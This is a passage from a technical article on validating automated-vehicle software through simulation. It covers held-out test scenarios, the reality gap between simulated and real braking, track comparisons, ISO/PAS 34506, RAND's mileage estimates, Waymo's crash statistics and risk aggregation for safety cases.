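The same can happen even when nobody works on individual scenarios. Suppose a team tries 50 versions of its software on a suite of 200 scenarios and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Suppose also that all 50 are equally good, each with a 5% chance of failing any scenario. A typical version would fail about ten times, but the best of the 50 would fail only about four times, by luck. The team would report a failure rate of 2% instead of 5%. On 200 new scenarios, the chosen version would fail about ten times.

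Public benchmarks carry the same risk, because many research groups compare their software on the same scenarios and publish the versions that do best. Bench2Drive's 220 routes are a useful common standard, but a high score is weaker evidence of how the software will perform on other roads if its developers used those routes to choose between designs.

One remedy is to hold back some scenarios that developers never see and that a separate team runs only on release candidates. If the software passes all 300 held-out scenarios drawn at random from the intended traffic, its failure rate in such traffic is below 1% with 95% confidence. The organizers of the AlpaSim competition similarly tested entries on private scenes.

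Held-out tests must also differ enough from those developers use. If one set contains a recorded cut-in at 12 m and the other the same recording with the gap changed to 12.1 m, the software will almost always pass both or fail both. It is better to hold back entire recordings, places or types of event.

These hidden tests lose their value with use. Once engineers have studied a failure to correct it, the scenario that exposed it belongs in the regression suite, and the separate team needs a new one. Even if the engineers receive only a total score, they can tune the software to the hidden tests by submitting many versions and keeping the best.

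Another remedy is to vary the tests for each release. A fixed suite with gaps of 12 m and 13 m would miss the earlier sensor fault between 12.2 and 12.8 m in every release. If testers instead shift each gap at random by up to half a meter, about 84 of the suite's 3,640 runs would fall within the faulty range the first time.

When a scenario is rerun with new parameter values, a failure may come from a harder test rather than worse software. Testers can tell which by running the old software version on the same values. A fixed set of tests is still useful alongside the varied one because it shows whether an old fault has returned.

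## Showing that the simulator can be trusted

A simulator can meet all four requirements and still give wrong results. Suppose the simulated ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 5 m/s². Testers can still set up and repeat a cut-in exactly, vary it 3,640 times, observe every distance and reuse the scenarios for the next release. But at a closing speed of 8 m/s and with a reaction time of half a second, the real car needs a gap of more than 10.4 m to avoid a collision, while the simulated one needs only 9.33 m. A cut-in at 10 m therefore passes in simulation but ends in a collision at 2 m/s on the road. In the whole batch, about 200 cut-ins pass when they should end in a collision. Running the batch again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every run uses the same braking rate.

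This simulator is precise but not accurate. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that even minor model errors can spread and significantly change a simulation's outcome.

### Checking the code and checking the models

Verification checks whether a program computes what its designers intended, while validation checks whether the results match the real world. For example, the designers' equation gives a stopping distance of 5.33 m for a car braking at 6 m/s² from 8 m/s. If the program gives 5.73 m because its time steps are too long, an engineer can find the error by solving the equation by hand. If the program gives 5.33 m but the real car needs 6.4 m, the code is correct and the model is wrong, which only a measurement on a real car can show.

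Carmakers have to qualify their simulation tools and, separately, validate their models. ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* explains that ISO 26262 requires them to qualify the tools they use to test safety-critical software, by specifying how they will use each tool and showing that it meets the specification. To validate the models, they compare simulated results with real experiments.

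A simulation can be invalid even when each of its models is valid. Schütt, Steimle and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* that connecting models creates new problems, and that they knew of no widely recognized method for checking the connections. For example, a camera model and a brake model may each match the measurements, but if the link between them delays every message by 0.1 s, a car approaching an obstacle at 8 m/s gets 80 cm closer to it before braking.

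Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the simulated car reacts in 0.6 s instead of the real car's 0.5 s, but brakes at 7.06 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 8 m/s, both cars need 9.33 m, so a comparison at that speed would not reveal the errors. At 15 m/s, the real car needs 26.25 m and the simulated one only 24.93 m, so cut-ins at 25 m and 26 m wrongly pass in simulation. Testers therefore have to validate the simulator's individual parts as well as the whole simulator.

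*Simulation Verification & Validation* (Zhang, 2022), a University of Warwick report, divides the moving parts of a simulation into four levels: overall traffic, vehicle, system and sensor. Comparing trajectories may be enough for traffic and vehicles, while sensors may require realistic graphics. The static scenery needs a separate check, so the report compares lidar scans of a real place with its digital copy.

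### How much realism a test needs

No simulator matches real roads in every respect, and few tests require one that does. The German research project VVM, which developed methods for testing automated vehicles in cities, used the questions it wanted to answer to determine how realistic its simulations had to be. It began with a criticality analysis, a search for the circumstances that make traffic dangerous and for their causes. *Requirements on Simulation Systems and Models Posed by a Criticality Analysis* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project turned these circumstances into requirements for openPASS, an open-source traffic simulator.

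For sensors, they asked which properties a model needs to show the effect of a particular danger. To simulate glare, for example, a physical camera model would have to reproduce overexposed pixels, which they consider very impractical because the result depends so much on the actual camera. A simpler model can make the software miss objects close to a bright light, or perceive them less accurately. This is enough to study what happens after the software misses a pedestrian, but it can't show whether a particular camera would miss one. For reflections, the model has to make a mirrored car appear twice instead, so that the software can brake for the copy.

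Simulated road users must also behave like real ones. A cyclist who reaches a pedestrian crossing may stop, may dismount and push the bicycle across, or may ride across. Riding across a 7 m road at 4 m/s takes less than 2 s, and walking takes about 5 s, so a model in which every cyclist dismounts would make the crossing look safer than it is. openPASS had no bicycle model, so the project built one in which each cyclist does one of the three at random. The probabilities have to come from observations of real cyclists.

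Some details don't matter, such as a parked van hiding a car whose path can never cross the ego vehicle's. Neurohr and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse model and adding detail only if that model can't answer the question.

The researchers worked through 12 scenarios at three city junctions. The first junction produced 22 requirements, the second 11 new ones and the third eight more. They expected this decline and see it as a sign that the list will eventually be complete. But the last scenario, which involved an ambulance, added four requirements, and a motorway cut-in would probably add more.

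The project did not meet all the requirements. openPASS became able to read weather conditions from a scenario file, but these conditions had no effect on its models. A tester could run the same cut-in in sunshine and in heavy rain, get identical results, and record both conditions as covered.

Even if the models respond, the setting can be misleading. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should check the nominal intensity of simulated rain and also whether the rain is distributed realistically and affects perception as real rain does.

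Neurohr and colleagues propose another check, which compares the effects of a cause in simulation and in real traffic instead of comparing individual runs. If parked cars that hide cyclists increase the measured danger by about the same amount in both, this supports using the simulator to study that problem. It would be weaker support for estimating a crash rate, because the increase can be right even if the overall level of danger is wrong.

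### Matching models to test cases

A team with thousands of test cases can't ask an expert to choose the models for each one. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, propose giving every model a contract that a program can read. The contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A contains the operating conditions for which the model is valid, and the guarantee G limits how far its results may be off under those conditions. Each test case has a contract as well, with the conditions of the scenario and the accuracy its verdict needs. The simulation is valid enough for the test if

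A(simulation) ⊇ A(test) and G(simulation) ⊆ G(test).

The first condition means that the models cover at least the conditions of the test. The second means that their errors are no larger than the test allows.

In the 12 m cut-in, the smallest distance is 2.67 m. If the rule requires 2 m, an error of up to 0.67 m leaves the verdict unchanged, so a brake model with an error of at most 0.3 m is good enough. Suppose the camera model can also be wrong by 0.05 s about when the software detects the other car. At 8 m/s, this adds as much as 0.4 m of error. The total of 0.7 m exceeds the 0.67 m margin, even though each model would be accurate enough if the other were perfect.

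The method can also work backwards from the test to find the requirements for a missing model. In this example, a new brake model would need an error below 0.27 m. If several combinations of models are valid, the program can choose the one that needs the least computing. It might pick a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, instead of a detailed model of every moving part. Monitors then check the recorded values of each run against the contracts, like the range checks for a lidar model in heavy rain.

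Braun and colleagues had not yet tested how well the method works in practice. Most importantly, its guarantee has to come from measurements. Someone also has to write a contract for every model and test case, and no list of conditions can cover everything that happens on a road. The method assumes that the connections between models add no errors, and learned models would need contracts based on probabilities.

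### A validation step by step

IAMTS's *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains*, from an international alliance for mobility testing, recommends validating simulations against physical tests. For the cut-in, such a validation could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose matched cases.** The testers pick some cut-ins that the car should survive easily, some that it can't survive, and several near the limit. If 95 of 100 cases were easy passes, a simulator that always returned "pass" would agree with the track 95% of the time.
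2. **Run them on a track.** They stage each case several times and record the actual gap, speeds and road conditions.
3. **Repeat them in simulation.** They use the measured values instead of the planned ones, so that a late lane change on the track doesn't count as a simulator error.
4. **Compare trajectories and verdicts.** Trajectories show how large the errors are, and verdicts show whether the errors matter.
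5. **Set a tolerance.** The testers decide how much margin a simulated pass needs before they accept it.
6. **State where the result holds.** They list the vehicle, speeds, gaps, weather and software version for which they made the comparison.

Suppose the testers stage the 12 m cut-in five times, and the simulated car keeps 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 m more distance than the real one. The average error is 0.4 m, and the simulator makes the car look safer than it is in every run. If the real brakes take 0.1 s to reach full force and the model leaves out this delay, that would explain the error. The testers can add the delay to the model, but they then need new track runs to check the correction, since they used the old ones to make it.

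If the testers leave the model as it is, they could add a margin for its error to the required 2 m. The largest error in the five track runs, 0.6 m, is probably too small a margin, because five runs rarely include the worst case. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the testers need a margin of 1.06 m to be 95% confident of covering 95% of future errors. The simulated 12 m run, with 2.67 m, would pass with the 0.6 m margin but is inconclusive with the 1.06 m margin. With 20 track runs and the same spread, the required margin would fall to 0.78 m.

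The tolerance doesn't necessarily apply at other speeds. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the same brake delay causes an error of 0.75 m instead of 0.4 m. The testers could measure the error at several speeds and interpolate between them, but they would have no evidence for speeds above the highest one tested, or for wet roads.

### Taking simulated failures to a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early comparison of this kind, which used a real car running Apollo 3.5, released in January 2019. The researchers built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, for the LGSVL simulator. In the test scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating,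 and how long the hesitation lasted.

The researchers simulated 1,294 cases. They counted a case as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, and 2% of the cases were unsafe. They then repeated seven cases on the track: two that were unsafe, three that were safe but close to unsafe cases in the parameter space, and two that were safe along with all their neighbors. A motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and about 25 runs took another half day.

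| Case in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
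| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were marginal or safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track (93.3%). If the simulation had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests. But the sample is too small to show reliably how often cases that are unsafe in simulation are also unsafe on the track, since five out of eight is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 25% and 92%.

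The simulation and track tests agreed much less on distances than on verdicts. In the third marginal case, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m away, while the real one came within 1.94 m in one run. Track runs of the same case also differed from each other by up to 11 m, partly because the dummy's platform couldn't start automatically and someone had to trigger it by hand at the end of a countdown.

To separate such differences from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the values measured on the track. They compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in meters and seconds combined. A trajectory that is 1 m off at one point, or 1 s late throughout, scores 1. The simulated trajectories differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, and from the real ones by 5.1 to 10.9. The simulation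 was more precise than accurate, and the researchers concluded that it could not yet support guarantees about the real car.

Several differences may explain the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly. Apollo also wouldn't start from the real car's exact position, so the simulated car started from a slightly different one. Simulated lidar data can be less dense than real data, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

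Even when the verdicts match, the software may have failed for different reasons in simulation and on the track. The crash on the track happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the likely cause was the planner, which switched between yielding and going first. To validate the simulator for perception tests, testers would have to compare what the software detected in each run as well as where the car went.

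The result holds only for a narrow range of conditions. The researchers left out a second group of unsafe cases because their equipment couldn't easily reproduce them, and the site had mostly flat streets with clear markings on fresh pavement. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes this kind of simplification as the main drawback of test tracks. A simulator that matches a track won't necessarily match a busy road.

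### Recent comparisons

*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines real and virtual elements in one test. The paper compares the platform's trajectories with real ones using several measures, one of which gives extra weight to large errors. It reports high consistency, with differences in an acceptable range. However, the acceptable difference depends on the test. An error of 35 cm does not affect the verdict for a cut-in at 25 m but can reverse it at 9 m.

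The choice of measure can also hide errors. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* describes a study in which the same planning and control software followed a path in CARLA and on a real road. The study compared steering angle, sideways error and other signals by their correlation, which measures whether two signals rise and fall together. The correlation would be perfect even if the simulated car always steered 20% more than the real one. The study also used the maximum cross-correlation, which can hide a delay because it shifts one signal in time until the two match best. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a delay of 0.3 s corresponds to 2.4 m of distance. These measures can show that a simulated car responds similarly to the real one, but they can't justify a verdict that depends on distance.

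Another approach is to replace some of the models with real parts. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) cites work on vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real car drives among simulated road users. The car's brakes and tires need no model, but the sensor data for the virtual traffic is still artificial. The survey also cites a Euro NCAP protocol for virtual tests of crash avoidance. Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars.

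### Running the same test in several simulators

Repeating a failure in another simulator is a cheaper check than a track test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) studied this with three lane-keeping systems and three simulators: BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Each system used a neural network to steer by camera images. On one 70 m road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

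The MultiSim method generates roads and runs each one in two simulators. Its search favors roads that differ from earlier ones and on which the car strays far from the center of its lane in both simulators, with similar results. A run fails if the car strays more than 2.2 m from the center. After the search, the researchers reran a selection of the failures five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as confirmed only if it recurred every time.

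The evaluation compared MultiSim with two other methods. One searches in a single simulator, and its failures counted as confirmed only if they recurred in both of the other simulators. The other, an earlier method, searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were confirmed, compared with 65% of the earlier method's and 47% of those from a single simulator. More than half of the failures found in one simulator therefore did not recur reliably in the other two.

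MultiSim's lead is partly due to how the comparison was designed. Its failures had already occurred in two simulators before the final check, while those from the single-simulator search had occurred in only one. Testers could get some of the same benefit by rerunning failures from a single-simulator search in a second simulator, as the researchers also recommend.

The averages combine very different results. When MultiSim used BeamNG and Donkey, Udacity reliably reproduced about 98% of the failures they agreed on for two of the driving systems, but only 26% for the third, TCP. BeamNG and Udacity were a better pair for TCP, with 80% of failures confirmed, so testers can't rely on one pair for every system.

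Some of the disagreement may be run-to-run variation, since a failure that recurred in only four of five reruns counted as unconfirmed. But the simulators also differed consistently. The car steered less sharply in Udacity than in the other two. In BeamNG, one system sometimes moved into the left lane on a short stretch before a left bend, but it stayed in its lane on the same road in Donkey.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that the search could skip them. For TCP, this raised the share of confirmed failures from 26% to 44%. The predicted disagreements lay between the roads that passed and those that failed, which makes sense because a small difference between simulators changes the result only when a test is close to the line between passing and failing. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a simulator that models braking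 at 5 m/s² and one that models it at 6 m/s² give different results only for gaps between 9.33 m and 10.4 m. Skipping such cases saves time, but these are the cases where testers most need an accurate simulator.

Agreement among the simulators shows that a failure doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one simulator, but not that it would happen on a road, which the study did not test. The simulators may also share errors. The researchers gave all three the same sunny weather and the same asphalt road on green grass, and two of them use the same game engine. If the brakes were too strong in every simulator, the vehicle would pass the cut-in at 10 m in all of them.

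A failure that appears in only one simulator can also be correct. If that simulator models grip on a wet road properly and two others do not, a majority vote would discard the only accurate result. Disagreement between simulators is therefore a good reason to test the case on a track rather than discard it.

### ISO/PAS 34506

On October 7, 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international scheme for deciding whether a virtual test environment for automated vehicles is good enough for safety tests. A virtual test environment is the simulator together with its models, data and tools. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO distinguishes from a full International Standard.

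Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: the performance of the environment, the process of developing it, and its use. In the brake example, a comparison with track runs could reveal that the simulated brakes are too strong, which is a performance problem. If a later update changed the tire model and nobody repeated the comparison, that would be a failure of the development process. An environment that performs well on dry roads can still produce worthless evidence if a tester uses it for heavy rain, which is a problem of use.

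The specification sets out criteria and procedures for open-loop and closed-loop environments, according to ISO (2026). An earlier draft gave software in the loop as an example and mentioned a possible extension of the scheme to hardware and vehicles in the loop. The published scope excludes the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, and the performance of the driving system itself. Developers must therefore check their brake and camera models separately, or errors that cancel out in one test may reappear in another. Qualifying the environment also does not show that the car is safe, since unsafe software can fail in an excellent simulator.

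The research behind the scheme began in Canada. Transport Canada invited bids for work on the problem in April 2021 (*Qualification of Virtual Testing Tools for Automated Driving Systems*, 2021). In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues (2022) described a method for measuring how well virtual results represent real ones. They first selected the most relevant safety measures, and took the operational design domain and the purpose of the test into account. They checked the method with physical tests at Transport Canada's Motor Vehicle Test Centre, used the findings to develop a qualification procedure, and planned a pilot study to test whether others could reproduce it.

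Work on the ISO document started in June 2024. Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick co-led it, and Transport Canada funded the underlying research. Highways News reports that the document can support the evidence manufacturers submit under the new UN Regulation No. 185, but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. The document's principles are also meant to apply to ships and aircraft.

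Wayve, a British developer of driving software, contributed to the specification. Daniel Quirke, who leads its policy work, welcomed a single recognized standard and said the company looks forward to its expansion to cover the latest simulation methods. He didn't name any, but world models such as Wayve's own GAIA-2 are an obvious candidate. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can compare the brake model with a real brake and state the speeds at which they agree. A world model may have no separate part to compare, and retraining it can change every scene it produces. The region of validity is also harder to define. If generated snow matches real snow on one street, the tester can't use a speed or distance limit to predict whether it will match on the next.

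## From simulation results to a claim of safety

Even with a trustworthy simulator and thousands of passed tests, developers still have to work out how often their car will injure someone on the road. The most direct method is to drive the car and count injuries, but this takes an enormous number of miles.

### The miles needed for proof on the road

RAND, an American research institute, calculated the distance from the human record. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose an automated car has a fatality rate of λ per mile and the deaths are independent of each other. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one, it must drive so far without a death that a car with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

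e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years, according to a RAND table that Fadaie reproduces. The American fatality rate had risen to 1.20 per 100 million miles by 2024, which lowers the required distance to 250 million miles.

A car that is safer than human drivers can still fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and if ten occur, it rises to 1.56 billion. The normal distribution used in earlier estimates is inaccurate for such small numbers of fatal crashes, so *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a different method for them.

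Measuring the fatality rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The relative error of a count of N deaths is about 1.96/√N at 95% confidence, so measuring the rate to within 20% requires data containing 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles.

### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance alone could only vary the reduction between about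 79% and 85%, so this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than the human drivers in the comparison.

The record is much less conclusive about deaths, even though its 271 million miles nearly match RAND's 275 million. RAND's figure assumes no deaths in any crash involving the cars, whoever is at fault. A single death in 271 million miles would put the upper limit at 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's published comparison also combines deaths and serious injuries. In an earlier count, Waymo reported 35 fewer such crashes, a 92% reduction, which implies three crashes instead of 38. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 77% to 98%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a later figure.

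All these comparisons depend on which human drivers are used as the baseline. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that the fatality rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new car on quiet city streets in good weather could therefore beat the national average without driving any better than a person would there. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

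A good road record still doesn't replace simulation. Many software versions drove the 271 million miles, but the next version has driven none of them. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs 55 weeks to reach 275 million, and by then its developers will probably have changed the software again. Koopman and Widen also point out that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. Deaths would then not be independent of each other, although RAND's formula assumes they are.

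Results from one city may not apply in another. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to Waymo's lower crash rate compared with humans.

Road driving also provides little evidence about rare events. If a load falls off a truck directly ahead once per 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered this about three times. Avoiding a crash all three times would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. A simulator can repeat the event thousands of times before a new version of the driving software reaches the road.

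### Adding up the risk

Simulation gives a failure probability for each type of scenario, and these have to be combined. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, multiply each failure probability by the share of real driving that the scenario type makes up, and add the results. To estimate harm, testers also need the severity of each type of crash:

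risk = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ.

Here fᵢ is how often the car meets scenario type i, pᵢ is the probability that it then crashes, and sᵢ is the average number of serious injuries per crash. The scenario types must not overlap, or the sum would count some crashes twice.

The following invented example has three types. All frequencies and injuries are per 100 million miles.

| Scenario type | Encounters | Crashes per encounter | Serious injuries per crash | Serious injuries |
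|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 8 million | 1.8 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.29 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Wrong-way driver | 20 (range 2 to 200) | 1 in 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 (range 0.2 to 20) |

Cut-ins cause 144 of the 158 crashes but only about 5% of the serious injuries. The best estimates give a total of 5.3 serious injuries, and pedestrians account for most of them. But nobody knows precisely how often the car will meet a wrong-way driver. The total is 3.5 at the low end of the range for that frequency and 23.3 at the high end, where wrong-way drivers account for 86% of the serious injuries.

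The uncertainty also raises the expected total. Suppose that 2 to 200 is a 95% range and that the true frequency is as likely to be double the best estimate as half of it. Doubling adds more than halving subtracts, so the average frequency is about 40, not 20. The wrong-way term then averages 4.0, making it the largest of the three, and the expected total becomes 7.3.

If the developer claims fewer than 10 serious injuries per 100 million miles, there is about a 15% chance that the claim is false. Running ten times as many simulations would hardly change this, because almost all the uncertainty is about how common wrong-way drivers are. Better traffic data would reduce that uncertainty. Improving the software enough to halve the crash probability in wrong-way encounters would lower the chance of a false claim to about 5%.

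The cut-in term is also less certain than it looks. With the wider spread of gaps from the earlier example, the crash rate is 28.6 in 100,000 and cut-ins cause 4.6 serious injuries instead of 0.29.

Harm can also be unacceptably distributed even when the total is low. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve the number of deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They argue that a net reduction in risk is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers should also check whether any group faces more danger than before. Developers can do this by totaling the risk separately for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. Waymo's earlier count includes such a breakdown, with 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 85% fewer involving cyclists and 81% fewer involving motorcyclists.

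### Carrying the simulator's error into the estimate

The simulator itself may give the wrong failure probability. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the failure rate in simulation with the rate on real roads, and requiring the two estimates to agree within a set tolerance at a set level of confidence.

In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least a 95% probability that the real and simulated rates differ by no more than two percentage points. Allowing for random error in both samples, that probability is 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it only to 91%. After developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

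Finally, the developers run 50,000 scenarios and find a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval applies only to the simulated car. If the real car's rate can differ from the simulated rate by up to two percentage points, it could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%, however many more scenarios they simulate.

The method works less well for crashes, because a few hundred real scenarios will usually contain none, and a simulator that also produces none would appear to agree with reality. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the quality of the physical models. They note that it is more serious for a simulator to miss a real danger, which can kill someone, than to produce a crash that would never happen on a road, which wastes an engineer's time.

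### Why a count of miles or passes is not a risk estimate

A developer can't tell what happened in a simulation from the number of miles simulated. The developer learns nothing about the third row in the table from a billion miles without a wrong-way driver.

The pass rate depends on the mix of tests. Suppose a suite contains 10,000 cut-ins, 1,000 pedestrian scenarios and 100 wrong-way drivers. With the crash probabilities in the table, the car fails about 21 tests and passes 99.8%. If the developer adds 100,000 more cut-ins, the pass rate rises to 99.98%, although the car is no safer.

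Full coverage doesn't provide a risk estimate either because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, it measures which situations the testers have tried, not how often the car will fail in traffic. The number of corrected faults can be just as misleading. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only once every 5,000 years on average. Removing hundreds of such faults may improve safety less than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

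Even for finding faults, chosen scenarios can be worse than random driving. Suppose a single fault makes the software fail in one of every 10,000 random scenarios. Then 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. If each chosen test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the fault, 10,000 chosen tests have only a 0.005% chance of missing it. But if the testers choose the wrong scenarios and the chance per test is only 1 in 100,000, they will miss the fault 90% of the time.

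### One claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can support. One of these might be that, on dry motorways, at most 6 in 100,000 cut-ins at a closing speed of 8 m/s end in a collision.

In the earlier example, 467 simulated runs gave an estimate of 1.8 in 100,000 with a 10% error. To allow for the simulator error measured on the track, the testers count every run with less than 1.06 m to spare as a collision. This raises the smallest survivable gap from 9.33 m to 10.39 m and the estimate to 4.4 in 100,000. Random error brings the upper limit to about 5.1 in 100,000, so the evidence supports a claim of at most 6 in 100,000 but not a claim of at most 2.

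Each step in this argument rests on a different property of the tests.

| Step | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Each run was the intended cut-in | Gap and closing speed as the other car entered the lane | Controllability |
| The runs represent real cut-ins | Distribution of gaps in recorded traffic, and the weight of each run | Parameterization |
| The verdicts are correct | Smallest distance in each run, and a record of what the software detected | Observability |
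| The results apply to this car | Software version, and the limits of every reused model | Reuse |
| Simulated distances match real ones | Track runs and the 1.06 m margin | Simulator validation |

An assessor can use such a table to look for the weakest step, which here is probably the distribution of gaps. If 1 in 1,000 drivers is as aggressive as in the earlier example, the true rate is at least 20.5 in 100,000 and the claim is false, even if every simulated run and every verdict is correct.

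### Using realistic tests to check simpler ones

Developers often rerun a few simulated tests on a track to see whether the results agree. If 20 tests that passed in simulation also pass on the track, that is still consistent with up to 14% of all simulated passes being wrong. As Koopman and Wagner propose, it is better to use the more realistic tests to check the assumptions and simplifications behind the simpler ones.

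For the cut-in, the assumptions might be these:

| Test | Assumption | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation without images | The software detects the other car within 0.2 s | Simulation with validated camera images, and recorded drives |
| Software in the loop | Computing adds no more than 0.1 s | The vehicle's own computer |
| Hardware in the loop | The brakes reach 6 m/s² within the time allowed | Test track |
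| Test track | The staged gaps and speeds are typical of traffic | Public roads |

A single measurement can then support or correct thousands of simulated results. Suppose the simulation assumes a total delay of 0.5 s before full braking, but the delay measured on the track is 0.6 s. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the car needs another 0.8 m, so the smallest gap that avoids a collision rises from 9.33 m to 10.13 m. Simulated cut-ins that passed with gaps between those two values should have failed, so the developers know which results to correct without staging every cut-in on the track.

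The approach works only for assumptions that someone has written down. Koopman and Wagner also want developers to separate questions that a single test campaign tends to mix together, such as whether the requirements are right, the model of the environment is good enough, the software meets the requirements, and the set of scenarios is sufficient. For example, a track run can confirm the braking delay without showing whether cut-ins were the right scenario to test.

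### Situations nobody modeled

The sum of risks covers only the scenario types on the developer's list. Leaving out the others amounts to assuming their risk is zero, so the sum needs another term for everything else.

Road driving gives an upper limit for this term. Suppose test cars with safety drivers cover 2 million miles without meeting any dangerous situation missing from the list. By the same calculation as RAND's, the car could still meet up to 150 of them per 100 million miles. If one in ten led to a serious injury, that would be up to 15 injuries, about twice the expected total for the three known types. More simulation of the known types can't reduce this limit.

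The number of new situations that test cars meet indicates how many remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of event types seen exactly once by the total number of events. If 1,000 unusual events include 40 types seen only once, the next unusual event has about a 4% chance of being a new type. The estimate applies only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove, and depends on how finely engineers divide events into types.

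The University of York similarly says that simulation can show that a system copes with known triggers of dangerous behavior but is less suited to arguing that the system can withstand unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Developers can also test the car's general response to situations it does not recognize, for example by placing an unfamiliar object in its lane and checking that it slows down or stops safely.

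### Monitoring after release

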